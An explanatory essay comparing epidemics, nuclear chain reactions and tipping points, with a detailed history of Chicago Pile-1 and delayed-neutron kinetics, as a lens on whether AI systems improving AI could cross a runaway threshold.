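# Early-warning lessons from epidemics, chain reactions and critical transitions

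## Thresholds, generations and doubling times

In a runaway process, each round of events sets off a larger one. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that split other nuclei, and in an epidemic, one sick person infects several more. Processes like these fade out below a threshold and grow above it, and the growth can go on for some time before anyone notices. Physicists and epidemiologists have spent most of a century learning to tell which side of the threshold a system is on, sometimes after serious mistakes. The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence, because AI companies use their current systems to help build the next ones. Whether the older experience helps there depends on how similar the processes are, and comparing them requires a few shared terms.

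Epidemics, chain reactions and critical transitions are all feedback loops, in which the output of one round becomes the input of the next. Feedback can also damp a change, as when a thermostat shuts off the heating in a warm room. Only reinforcing loops run away, and the most useful thing to know about one is how much comes back from each round.

### Why one is the dividing line

For a chain reaction, physicists call that quantity the multiplication factor, k: the average number of fissions that each fission causes in the next generation. *Neutron multiplication factor*, a University of Idaho textbook chapter, instead defines k as the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the one before. Each fission releases several neutrons, so k could in principle be well above one, but many neutrons never cause another fission. According to a training text from the IAEA,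 the UN's nuclear agency, some leak out of the reactor and others are absorbed by material that cannot split. When production exactly matches these losses, k equals one and the reactor is critical. Below one, the reactor is subcritical and the reaction dies away; above one, it is supercritical and the reaction grows.

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Its starting value, R0, applies when nobody is yet immune. The simplest epidemic model shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose that an infectious person passes the disease on at a rate β per day while everyone else is susceptible, and recovers at a rate γ per day. If S people out of a population N are still susceptible, the number of infectious people, I, changes at the rate

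dI/dt = βI(S/N) − γI

Early on, S/N is almost one, so the number of infectious people grows if β exceeds γ and shrinks if β is below γ. An infection lasts 1/γ days on average, so one person infects β/γ others. This ratio is R0, and it exceeds one exactly when β exceeds γ. *Toward Standardizing a Lexicon of Infectious Disease Modeling Terms* gives the same threshold. R0 depends on how people live as much as on the germ, and Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, warn against treating it as a biological constant.

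The value k = 1 matters so much because each generation multiplies the quantity by k again, so n generations multiply it by k to the power n. Over 1,000 generations, a factor of 0.99 shrinks a quantity to about 0.00004 of its original size, while a factor of 1.01 multiplies it about 21,000 times. But in a single generation, 100 cases would lead to 99 with the first factor and 101 with the second, and the random scatter in a count of that size is about ten. The basic difficulty of early warning is that a difference so important in the long run is invisible in one generation of small numbers.

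*Inference for epidemic models with time‐varying infection rates*, a study of a moth that infests oak trees in the UK, notes that an outbreak can die out by chance even when R0 is above one. This happens more often the closer R0 is to one. If the number of others each case infects follows a Poisson distribution (the usual pattern for independent chance events), an outbreak that starts from a single case dies out about 11 percent of the time when the average is 2.5 and about 98 percent of the time when it is 1.01. A supercritical process can therefore die out repeatedly before one start takes hold, so a string of failed starts is weak evidence that the multiplication factor is below one.

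### From generations to days

Neither k nor R measures how fast growth happens. That also depends on the generation time, T, which is the average time to go once round the loop. In a disease, T is the average time between a person becoming infected and infecting someone else.

After a time t, the process has gone through t/T generations, so a quantity that started at N0 has grown to N0 × k^(t/T). It has doubled when k^(t/T) equals 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives (t/T) × ln k = ln 2, and solving for t gives the doubling time, D:

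D = T × ln 2 / ln k

In an illustrative epidemic with an R of 2.5 and a generation time of 5 days, cases double every 5 × ln 2 / ln 2.5 days, or about 3.8 days. In a month the disease goes through six generations, and the sixth contains about 244 cases for each one at the start.

Generation time can matter far more than the factor k. When k is 1.01, doubling takes about 70 generations in any process. For the epidemic just described, that is 348 days, which leaves ample time to react. According to the IAEA text, the average lifetime of a neutron in a reactor can be as little as a ten-millionth of a second, in which case doubling would take seven millionths of a second. Engineers can control reactors largely because of delayed neutrons, a small share that emerge seconds to minutes after fission and greatly lengthen the average generation.

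The formula assumes that every generation interval equals the mean, as *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a study of two mosquito-borne viruses in the Netherlands, points out. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives the general relation for intervals that vary. If they follow a gamma distribution (a flexible curve for waiting times) with shape a and rate b, the daily growth rate is b × (R^(1/a) − 1). With R at 2.5 and a mean interval of 5 days, the doubling time is 3.8 days if the intervals don't vary, 3.4 days if they vary moderately (a = 4) and 2.3 days if they vary widely (a = 1). Variation shortens the doubling time because early infections cause further infections sooner, which more than makes up for the late ones.

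*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, applies the same doubling-time formula to AI systems that improve AI systems. It also warns against treating doubling time as generation time. A loop that doubles its input in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two seconds, but the two can behave quite differently later because the length of the loop limits how quickly the process can speed up.

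### Three shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same fraction in every equal interval of time, so its doubling time is constant. This happens when k and T are both constant. Early epidemics grow almost exponentially because, as *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* explains, the exponential phase lasts as long as the fall in the number of susceptible people has a negligible effect.

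Growth is faster than exponential when the growth fraction itself rises and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next half a year, and so on, the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never passes 4, so on paper the quantity reaches infinity within four years. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with making this argument in 1985 about computers that design faster computers. But growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. Forethought gives the example of a measure that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would eventually outgrow every exponential but still be finite on any given date. To reach infinity by a fixed date, the generation time has to fall towards zero quickly enough for infinitely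 many generations to fit into a finite time. Training runs, experiments and chip factories all take some minimum time, so Forethought expects a floor. If each generation went on adding the same proportion, growth at that floor would become exponential again, though perhaps very fast.

Growth can also level off. In the simple epidemic model, each case infects R0 × S/N others, where S/N is the share of people still susceptible. With an R0 of 2.5, this number, the effective R, falls to one when 40 percent are still susceptible. The number of infectious people peaks at that point and then declines. In the logistic, the standard equation for growth that levels off, the relative growth rate is proportional to 1 − A/K, where A is the present size and K the ceiling. At one percent of the ceiling, the rate is one percent below that of a pure exponential, a gap few real measurements could detect. People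 who see only the early part of such a curve therefore generally cannot tell where the ceiling is.

The three shapes can also follow one another. Forethought sketches an AI trajectory that begins as an exponential at the speed of human research, steepens as AI takes over more of the work, becomes a faster exponential and then flattens.

The shape of a growth curve can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. This problem hardly arises for cases and neutrons, which can be counted, but it is serious for AI because researchers do not agree on a unit of capability.

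### Two kinds of threshold

The first kind of threshold is a factor passing one. Just above it, growth is slow, and the eventual damage is also small, at least where something like immunity stops the process. In the simple epidemic model, an R0 of 1.01 ends with about 2 percent of people infected, compared with about 18 percent at 1.1 and about 89 percent at 2.5.

Other systems stay in a stable state until that state ceases to exist. The usual example is a shallow lake. Farm runoff adds nutrients year after year, and for a long time water plants keep the lake clear. Past a certain load, algae cloud the water, the plants lose their light and die, and the lake turns murky. Cutting the runoff back to last year's level does not clear the lake, because the plants that kept it clear are gone.

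A one-line equation has the essential feature:

dx/dt = m − x²

In the equation dx/dt = m − x², x is some property of the system and m is an outside condition that worsens as it slowly falls. While m is positive, x has a stable resting point at √m and returns to it after small knocks in either direction. It also has an unstable resting point at −√m, and a shock that knocks x below that point sends it falling without return. As m falls, the two points move together. They meet at m = 0, and below zero no resting point remains, so x falls from wherever it is. (In a real lake the fall stops at the murky state, which the equation leaves out.) The system recovers from small knocks at a rate of 2√m, so recovery slows as m approaches zero. Ecologists call this critical slowing down and have tried to use it as a warning sign.

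Mathematicians call both kinds of threshold bifurcations. In the epidemic, the disease-free state still exists when R passes one but is no longer stable, since a single case can now start an outbreak. In the lake, the clear state itself vanishes, and the abrupt shift that follows is called a critical transition or tipping point. Observers can estimate a factor such as R from growth already under way. But a system whose stable state is about to vanish may show no growth beforehand, so observers have to look for subtler changes in how it responds to disturbance.

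### The AI research loop

Developers already use AI systems to write code, run experiments and make the training of later systems more efficient. This feedback, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones, is called the AI research loop. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) described the idea long before it was put into practice. It imagined a machine that far surpassed every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention that people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Writers often leave out this condition, though Gizmodo includes it.

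Good's argument moves quickly from "better" machines to an "explosion", but whether one follows depends on the size of each gain. If each machine designed a successor 10 percent better than itself, the improvement would have no limit. If the gains were instead 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, halving each time, every machine would still be better than its designer, but the total improvement would never exceed about 21 percent. The dispute is therefore over whether improved machines add to the research effort faster than progress gets harder. Under the test in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), each doubling comes sooner than the last if doubling the research input more than doubles the output. At least one researcher has expressed the same comparison as an AI reproduction number, again with a threshold of one. AI can contribute a lot to its own development without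 passing any such test, because progress today also draws heavily on extra people, money and chips from outside. Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress would speed up even without those additions.

Nobody has yet recorded an AI research loop crossing a threshold from beginning to end, so people look for guidance to older runaway processes such as reactors and epidemics, which have been described with equations, measurements and well-documented mistakes. Turing (1950), in the paper that introduced his test for machine intelligence, compared a mind to an atomic pile, the early name for a nuclear reactor. He suggested that an idea entering most minds is like a neutron entering a pile below critical size. It causes a disturbance that dies away, producing on average less than one idea in reply. In a few supercritical minds, a single idea may grow into a whole theory. He then asked whether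 a machine could be made supercritical. He did not claim that the comparison proved anything, and he described these passages as "recitations tending to produce belief".

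## From Szilard's idea to Chicago Pile-1, 1933–1942

The atomic pile in Turing's comparison was a real machine. A team under the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi started the first one in Chicago in December 1942, about eight years before Turing wrote. Epidemics killed people long before anyone could explain them, but the idea of a neutron chain reaction came nine years before the first pile and five years before anyone knew of a material that could carry the reaction.

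### An idea without a material

In September 1933, newspapers reported a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who talked of releasing atomic energy on an industrial scale was talking "moonshine". He was right about the methods of the day. Physicists could break up light nuclei by firing particles at them, but one collision did not cause another, and nearly every particle missed, so the beam used far more energy than the few hits released.

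Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, read the report and wanted to prove Rutherford wrong. In his memoir *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, Anderson, a physicist who worked with both men, writes that the answer came to Szilard as he crossed a street. An element could sustain a chain reaction if each of its atoms released two neutrons when split by one. In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a patent that described the laws of such a reaction. A novel by H. G. Wells had given him a vivid picture of atomic war, so he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He proposed beryllium as the material, but it turned out to be stable.

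Fermi's group in Rome was already working with a suitable element. They were bombarding uranium with neutrons and thought they had made elements heavier than uranium. In 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack objected in print that the group had not ruled out much lighter products, and that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. She offered no supporting experiment or calculation, and physicists believed that a neutron could only chip a nucleus, so nobody followed up her suggestion. Fermi had in fact been splitting uranium, as she suggested, but he did not find out until more than four years later.

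In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium atom has little more than half the mass of a uranium atom. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released about 200 million electronvolts, about 50 million times the energy a carbon atom releases when it burns. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) reports that four American laboratories confirmed the result before a January 1939 conference in Washington ended.

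### Alarm and caution

Whether a chain reaction was possible now depended on how many neutrons each fission released. Three groups looked for these neutrons early in 1939: Hans von Halban, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Lew Kowarski in Paris; Fermi's group at Columbia University in New York; and Szilard and Walter Zinn, on another floor of the same building as Fermi's group. All three found neutrons, though Anderson, who worked in Fermi's group, considers none of these first experiments really conclusive.

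Fermi and Szilard had the same results but drew opposite practical conclusions. Szilard later recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when pressed for a number, said ten percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi answered that ten percent was not remote if it meant that people might die of it. Szilard liked to joke that Fermi thought it conservative to play down the chance of success, whereas he himself thought it conservative to assume success and take precautions. According to Anderson, Szilard convinced himself that uranium and graphite would work because any other assumption seemed too risky. The two men disagreed about which mistake would be worse. Ten percent may have been a fair estimate given what anyone knew in the spring of 1939, and the later success does not prove otherwise. But fission had been discovered in Berlin, and a ten percent chance of a German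 bomb justified spending a good deal of money and effort.

Szilard wanted to keep the neutron results out of the journals, but the Paris group refused and published in *Nature*, and the Columbia papers appeared soon afterwards. Withholding did not become normal practice among American physicists until 1940. To set an example, Szilard held back Anderson's doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. Columbia paid a $75 deposit to guarantee its eventual publication so that Anderson could still receive his degree.

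Governments were slow to act. Fermi spoke cautiously to the US Navy in March 1939, without result. Szilard then wrote a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, and it reached President Roosevelt in October. The letter described a chain reaction as almost certain and warned that Germany might build atomic bombs. At the meeting that followed, an Army representative told the physicists that morale, not weapons, won wars. Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, politely asked whether the Army's budget could then be cut, and the physicists got the $6,000 they wanted for graphite.

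Much of the later push came from Britain, where the MAUD Committee, a group of physicists, reported in July 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943. An American review committee, whose first report in May had emphasized power generation, grew steadily more confident over the same months, partly because of what it heard from the British. On 6 December 1941, almost three years after the discovery of fission and the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States announced an "all-out" effort.

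### Measuring k in small piles

When the US government made that commitment, nobody had yet measured a multiplication factor, k, above one. In September 1941 Fermi's group had tested a column of uranium oxide and graphite, 8 feet square and 11 feet high, and measured a k of 0.87.

That figure was the group's estimate of k for a pile so big that no neutrons leaked out. The column itself was far too small to come near a chain reaction, but leakage matters less as a pile grows, because a large pile has less surface for its volume. If k was below one even without leakage, no amount of uranium would sustain a chain reaction. Fermi had found a way to measure this value on a small scale. The group put a neutron source near the bottom of a column and measured how quickly the number of neutrons fell with height. Leakage alone would reduce it at a known rate. If it fell more slowly than that, the material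 was producing more neutrons than it absorbed, and k for an endless pile was above one.

The value of 0.87 could be improved, since the materials were impure and the uranium oxide was not dense enough. The work moved to the University of Chicago in 1942, and the physicists built about thirty such test piles there and in New York. Fermi's declassified report on the project, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), gives a k of about 1.04 for uranium oxide in the best graphite and about 1.07 for uranium metal. A pile made from these materials could lose roughly five percent of its neutrons through the surface and still sustain a chain reaction. The physicists still had to find out how big the pile needed to be, without overshooting.

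### Counting neutrons below the threshold

Uranium gives off a few neutrons all the time, because now and then a nucleus splits without being hit. In a subcritical pile each of these neutrons starts a chain that soon dies out. Suppose that S such neutrons appear in every generation. At any moment the pile contains the S newest ones, the Sk neutrons descended from the previous batch, the Sk² from the batch before that, and so on:

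S(1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = S/(1 − k)

With k at 0.90, the pile holds 10 times as many neutrons as the source supplies in a generation. At 0.99 it holds 100 times as many, and at 0.999, 1,000 times as many. The total builds up because the source never stops and the survivors of all the earlier generations add together. A rise in k from 0.99 to 0.999 would barely show in a single generation, but it multiplies the total by ten.

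A physicist can find the threshold from the inverse of the count, but not from the steepening count itself. The inverse is proportional to 1 − k, so it falls in a straight line as k rises and reaches zero when k is one. In the three cases above, 1 − k is 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The physicist can therefore plot the inverse against the size of the pile, extend the line to zero, and read off the critical size while the pile is still safely below it.

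The method is slow because the count takes time to settle. After n generations it has reached 1 − kⁿ of its final value, so getting to 90 percent takes about 22 generations at a k of 0.90, about 230 at 0.99 and about 2,300 at 0.999. Near the threshold, a count taken too soon would be too low and would make the threshold seem further off than it was.

Fermi's team began stacking the pile on 16 November 1942, in a squash court under the stands of a disused football stadium. From the 15th layer on, the crew took a count at the end of each shift. Every night they also left a piece of indium foil near the centre, where neutrons made it radioactive, and measured its activity the next morning. The crew kept strips of cadmium, a strong absorber of neutrons, in slots in the pile. They took the strips out once a day for the reading and then locked them in again. Fermi found that any one strip could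 hold the pile below critical.

He also had to correct for the pile's growth. A bigger pile has more uranium and loses a smaller share of its neutrons, so the count at its centre would rise with the square of its radius even if the material only just replaced the neutrons it absorbed. He therefore divided the square of the radius by the count, and this number fell as the pile grew. The table gives some of his values. The last column extends a straight line through each row and the one above it to the layer where the number would reach zero.

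| Layers completed | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ activity | Straight line reaches zero at layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53.0 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.3 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

The points lie on a slightly bowed curve, so extrapolating a straight line from the early points predicts the threshold too soon, which errs on the side of safety. Later extrapolations are more accurate. Fermi estimated that the pile would become critical at about the 56th layer. The team had planned a sphere of about 75 layers inside a balloon-cloth bag, so that they could pump out the air if necessary to sustain the reaction. They did not need to remove the air or complete the sphere.

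The nightly counts also corrected an error in the earlier measurements. When Fermi compared the finished pile with the small test piles, he found that the tests had understated k by 0.003 or 0.004. His figures imply that, because of this small error, the tests alone would have put the critical radius at about 367 centimetres instead of about 355. The difference was about three layers at the rate the pile was growing, so a team that trusted the tests and stopped counting could have built past the threshold without knowing it.

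### The run of 2 December 1942

Anderson's night shift finished the 57th layer in the early hours of 2 December. With one cadmium strip still in, Anderson could tell from the neutron count that pulling it would make the pile critical. Fermi had foreseen that he would be tempted to do so and had made him promise to lock all the strips in and go to bed.

The next day Fermi used the last control rod as he had used the layers. The physicist George Weil drew the rod out to a mark, and at 10:37 Fermi pointed to where the trace on the recorder's chart would level off. He was right, then and at each of the next steps. Levelling off meant that k was still below one and that the source and the losses were in balance. Shortly after 11:30 an automatic safety rod slammed in because its trip point was set too low, and Fermi sent everybody to lunch. In the afternoon, after two more steps, he asked Weil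 to draw the rod out another foot and told Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, that the trace would now keep climbing. Over the next few minutes he calculated the rate of rise several times. When he saw that it was constant, which indicated exponential growth, he announced that the reaction was self-sustaining.

With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006. Fermi reported that the reaction doubled about every minute and had a "relaxation time", the time it takes to grow by a factor of 2.7, of about two minutes. That relaxation time corresponds to a doubling time of 1.4 minutes. Popular accounts say that the reaction doubled every two minutes, probably through confusion with the relaxation time. Delayed neutrons made the rise slow enough for people to follow.

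Accounts of how long the pile ran vary from under five minutes to 28. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's history, which draws on interviews with participants and on the chart, Weil pulled the rod at 3:25 p.m. and Fermi called for the emergency rod at 3:53, 28 minutes later. A footnote in the same history moves the start to 3:36, on Anderson's word, which leaves 17 minutes. Argonne National Laboratory's *7 things you might not know about the worlds first nuclear reactor* also says the pile ran for 28 minutes, but another Argonne history gives 28 minutes as the time it took to achieve the chain reaction, at 3:53. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *75 years of science and technology* says less than five minutes, and Xconomy's *Milestones of Innovation 15* says four and a half. Anderson remembers that Fermi made his announcement, waited "another minute, then another", and then shut the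 pile down. The likeliest explanation is that the figures measure different things. The 28 minutes, or 17 with the corrected start, run from the last pull of the rod to the shutdown, and the shorter figures cover only the end of that period.

The reaction cannot have doubled every two minutes for the full 28 minutes, although Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) and If Anyone Builds It's *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, which both use the pile to discuss AI, describe it that way. Fourteen doublings would be a 16,000-fold rise. The run ended at about half a watt, which by Fermi's conversion formula corresponds to a foil reading of about 2.2 million counts per minute. A 16,000-fold rise to that level would have had to start from about 130 counts per minute, and the pile had passed that reading before its 25th layer. The reading at layer 54 was already within eight doublings of half a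 watt. So the reaction probably grew a few hundredfold at most, and for part of the time it must have risen more slowly than it could have with the rod fully out.

### Why the warning could be trusted

Fermi could predict where the trace would level off because he knew from theory which quantity to plot and what it meant when that quantity reached zero. Someone with the same foil readings but no theory would have seen a number that grew faster each night, and could easily have expected the 57th layer to have roughly the same effect as the 56th. The theory also concerned something that instruments could count directly. The uranium supplied its own steady stream of neutrons, and a piece of foil gave a new reading each morning.

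The team also controlled the pace. They added a few layers a night and could stop after any layer, and the pile stayed as they had left it while they did their calculations. That control mattered as much as the theory, because a subcritical neutron count is reliable only if it has time to settle.

Nobody involved thought the theory covered everything. The team had planned to build the pile in a forest outside the city, but labour trouble delayed construction there. Anderson quotes Compton's account of allowing it on campus instead. Compton's one worry was that something unforeseen might happen at energies nobody had handled before. He did not ask the university's president, who would have had to say no. During the run, three men stood above the pile with a cadmium solution, ready to flood it if the rods failed.

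An unforeseen problem did arise in September 1944, when the first large plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, lost power within hours of starting up. A form of xenon produced by fission was absorbing neutrons as it accumulated. At half a watt, Chicago Pile-1 had produced far too little xenon for the counts taken in the squash court to reveal the effect. The xenon happened to lower k, and the engineers overcame the problem by loading more uranium.

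## Delayed neutrons and the control of a chain reaction

People could steer Fermi's pile by hand because its chain reaction took a minute or more to double. A neutron in a graphite pile lasts roughly a thousandth of a second before a nucleus absorbs it. If every neutron came out immediately, the doubling-time formula with k at 1.0006 would give about 1.2 seconds, and the reaction would have grown a millionfold in under half a minute. It grew fifty to seventy times more slowly than that because six or seven neutrons in every thousand come out late.

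### Prompt and delayed neutrons

Baker, Bistline and colleagues (1945) estimated in *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, that nearly all fission neutrons emerge within about a trillionth of a second of the split. Physicists call these prompt neutrons.

The others, the delayed neutrons, come from the fragments of the split nucleus. A fragment usually has too many neutrons for its number of protons, so it undergoes beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron. The IAEA's *Delayed Fission Neutrons* (1968), the proceedings of an expert panel, explains that some decays leave the new nucleus with enough energy to emit a neutron as well. That neutron leaves at once, but the beta decay before it may take seconds or minutes, so delayed neutrons appear at the rate at which these fragments, known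 as precursors, decay.

Physicists sort the precursors into six groups by half-life, the time it takes half of them to decay. The figures below, for uranium-235, come from *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, part of a US Department of Energy handbook.

| Half-life of the precursors (seconds) | Delayed neutrons per 100,000 fission neutrons |
|---|---|
| 55.7 | 21 |
| 22.7 | 142 |
| 6.2 | 127 |
| 2.3 | 257 |
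| 0.61 | 75 |
| 0.23 | 27 |

Together they make up 0.65 percent of all the neutrons, and their average delay is about 13 seconds.

The six groups are a convenience, since there are many more than six kinds of precursor. Keepin, Wimett and Zeigler (1957), in *Delayed Neutrons from Fissionable Isotopes of Uranium, Plutonium, and Thorium*, irradiated samples of a few grams, sent them through a pneumatic tube to a counter and recorded how the neutron emission decayed over 500 seconds. When they fitted the decay curve with five half-lives, the calculation did not converge. When they added a seventh, its share was indistinguishable from zero.

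### Why the pile rose slowly

Reactor physicists usually measure the distance from critical by the reactivity, ρ, which is (k − 1)/k. It is zero at critical, negative below and positive above. When k is 1.0006, ρ is 0.0006. They write the delayed fraction as β, which is unrelated to the infection rate β in the epidemic model.

With k at 1.0006, each generation of neutrons is slightly larger than the last only if delayed neutrons are counted. The factor for prompt neutrons alone is 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994. The pile is therefore subcritical on prompt neutrons alone, and any chain they carry dies out, usually within a second. Such a chain contains on average 1/(1 − 0.994) neutrons, by the same sum that gave the neutron count in a subcritical pile. This is about 169 if the factor is not rounded first.

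Those 169 neutrons cause fissions that leave behind precursors, which later release about 1.10 delayed neutrons. Each delayed neutron starts another short chain, which leaves enough precursors to release another 1.10. The pile therefore behaves like a slow chain reaction with a factor of 1.10 and a generation time of 13 seconds. The number of neutrons doubles in about seven of these generations, or around a minute and a half.

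The standard description of this behaviour is a pair of equations known as point kinetics. It treats the reactor as a single point and, in its simplest form, lumps all the precursors into one group:

dn/dt = ((ρ − β)/Λ) n + λC

dC/dt = (β/Λ) n − λC

Here n is the number of neutrons, C the number of precursors, Λ the prompt generation time and λ the rate at which precursors decay, about 0.078 per second. While ρ is smaller than β, the prompt chains lose neutrons faster than they make them, and the precursors make up the shortfall through the term λC. The neutron count adjusts to that supply so quickly that dn/dt is small compared with the other terms, which gives n ≈ ΛλC/(β − ρ). Putting this into the second equation gives

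dC/dt ≈ (λρ/(β − ρ)) C

This is exponential growth, with a relaxation time (for growth by a factor of 2.7) of

P ≈ (β − ρ)/(λρ)

Reactor physicists now call this time the period. For the Chicago pile it comes to 0.0059/(0.078 × 0.0006), or about 126 seconds, so the pile should have doubled every 87 seconds. A calculation with all six groups gives a period of about 110 seconds and a doubling time of 76. Either version fits the two minutes and one minute that Fermi reported, as far as his rounding allows. (The mix-up between the two times goes back at least to the government's official account of the bomb project. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, defines the relaxation time as the time to double.)

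The agreement may be partly circular. Fermi may well have calculated 1.0006 from the timed rise and delayed-neutron data, which is how Baker and colleagues later measured k at Los Alamos. But the size of the pile gives a rough independent check. About five percent of the neutrons leaked out, and this share is inversely proportional to the square of the radius. By Fermi's radii, each of the last layers therefore added about 0.001 to k. The crew had stacked about one layer more than the critical size, so k must have been within about 0.001 of one. Without delayed neutrons, the neutron population in such a pile would have doubled in around a second.

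Close to critical, ρ is tiny compared with β, and the period is nearly β/(λρ), so it should be inversely proportional to the reactivity. Fermi found this when he moved the control strip. With the strip one centimetre out from its critical position, the period was about four hours, and at greater distances it was proportionally shorter. By the formula, that centimetre changed k by only about six millionths. To run the pile at a chosen level, an operator pulled the last strip all the way out, waited a few minutes, and pushed it back to about the critical position when the meters reached that level. After that, moving it a centimetre or two now and then was enough, mostly to compensate for changes in atmospheric pressure. The team had also built an automatic regulator but seldom used it, because manual control was so easy.

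### Prompt critical

Raising k further would have made the pile harder to control. Each delayed neutron eventually leads to β/(β − ρ) new ones. That number is 1.10 at a reactivity of 0.0006, 1.9 at 0.003, 4.3 at 0.005 and 13 at 0.006. It climbs because the prompt chains get longer. When ρ equals β, the chains no longer die out, and the reaction can grow before any precursor decays. This state, called prompt critical, occurs in uranium-235 at a k of about 1.0065. Physicists call a reactivity equal to β one dollar and a hundredth of that a cent, so the Chicago pile, with all its control rods out, was at about nine cents.

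The formula for the period does not contain Λ, the prompt generation time, which hardly affects the growth rate below prompt critical but almost entirely determines it above. The table compares a graphite pile with a fast reactor, in which neutrons cause fission without first slowing down. *Lecture 19 notes*, from a reactor course at Brigham Young University, put the prompt lifetime in a fast reactor at about a ten-millionth of a second. The doubling times assume uranium-235 and all six groups of precursors.

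| Reactivity | Graphite pile (Λ = 0.001 s) doubles in | Fast reactor (Λ = 0.0000001 s) doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 76 s | 75 s |
| 0.003 | 5.4 s | 4.8 s |
| 0.005 | 1.3 s | 0.8 s |
| 0.0065 (prompt critical) | 0.6 s | 0.004 s |
| 0.007 | 0.45 s | 0.00014 s |
| 0.010 | 0.17 s | 0.00002 s |

At a reactivity of 0.0006, power doubles in almost the same time in the fast reactor and the pile, although a neutron generation is ten thousand times shorter in the fast reactor. At 0.007, power doubles more than three thousand times as quickly in the fast reactor as in the pile.

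In general, when a small part of the feedback arrives late, that part sets the pace of growth until the fast part can sustain growth alone, after which the fast part sets it. The growth rate just above critical is therefore almost no guide to the rate just past the second threshold. It does give some warning that the threshold is near, because doubling times shorten much faster than the reactivity rises. In the table, a fivefold rise in reactivity from 0.0006 to 0.003 cuts the doubling time about fifteenfold. This warning helps only someone who can measure the reactivity or is raising it in known steps, and it gives no information about Λ.

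Baker and his colleagues ran into this problem early in 1945, when they built an assembly that could pass prompt critical for about a hundredth of a second at a time. They could not hold it there to take readings. Instead, they measured doubling times below the threshold, down to about two seconds, and stopped because shorter ones were hard to measure and "increasingly dangerous". They calculated the reactivity from these times and extrapolated the results to find where prompt critical lay. To find the generation time, they needed other evidence, which they took from the bursts and a separate experiment.

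If Anyone Builds It describes the 0.65 percent as the margin between a useful reactor and one that explodes, which is too strong for a graphite pile. Just past prompt critical, the Chicago pile's power would have doubled about twice a second. That is too fast for a person at the controls and quite possibly disastrous, but a bomb's power doubles in around 10 nanoseconds. The safety rods in Chicago took about two seconds to go in, and at a reactivity of 0.007 the pile's power would have doubled four or five times in that time. The fast reactor's power could have doubled some 14,000 times, though in practice the fuel would heat up and expand long before that and end the reaction.

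### Plutonium's smaller margin

Plutonium-239 has a delayed fraction of only about 0.21 percent. Its fissions leave fewer of the precursors that emit delayed neutrons. Keepin and colleagues measured 0.0063 delayed neutrons per plutonium fission, compared with 0.0165 for uranium-235. Each plutonium fission also releases more neutrons in total, which further reduces the delayed fraction.

Plutonium's smaller margin matters in two ways. First, the same small reactivity produces faster growth. A reactivity of 0.0006 uses up more than a quarter of plutonium's margin but less than a tenth of uranium's, and the simple formula gives a doubling time roughly four times shorter for plutonium. Second, a mistake that is recoverable in a uranium reactor can take a plutonium reactor past the second threshold, prompt critical. If an operator pulls a rod too far and adds 0.003, a plutonium reactor passes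 that threshold, while a uranium reactor doubles its power every five seconds or so, slowly enough for rods that take two seconds to stop the growth.

Most reactors lie somewhere in between. DOE's *Delayed Neutron Fractions for Various Fuels* (1993) gives the delayed fraction for a mixture as an average weighted by how many neutrons each material supplies. If half the neutrons came from uranium-235 and half from plutonium-239, the fraction would be about 0.43 percent. Ordinary uranium fuel breeds plutonium as the reactor runs, which shrinks the margin. In reactors whose fuel circulates, according to the IAEA, some precursors also leave the core before they decay, so the neutrons that would have slowed the reaction appear elsewhere.

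### What physicists knew before the pile ran

Richard Roberts, R. C. Meyer and P. Wang found delayed neutrons in Washington early in 1939, within weeks of the news of fission. According to *Richard Brooke Roberts*, a biographical memoir from National Academies Press, the neutrons released by fission were hard to pick out while a beam of other neutrons was striking the uranium, so Roberts's group looked for any that came out after they switched the beam off. They found some, with a half-life of about 12 seconds.

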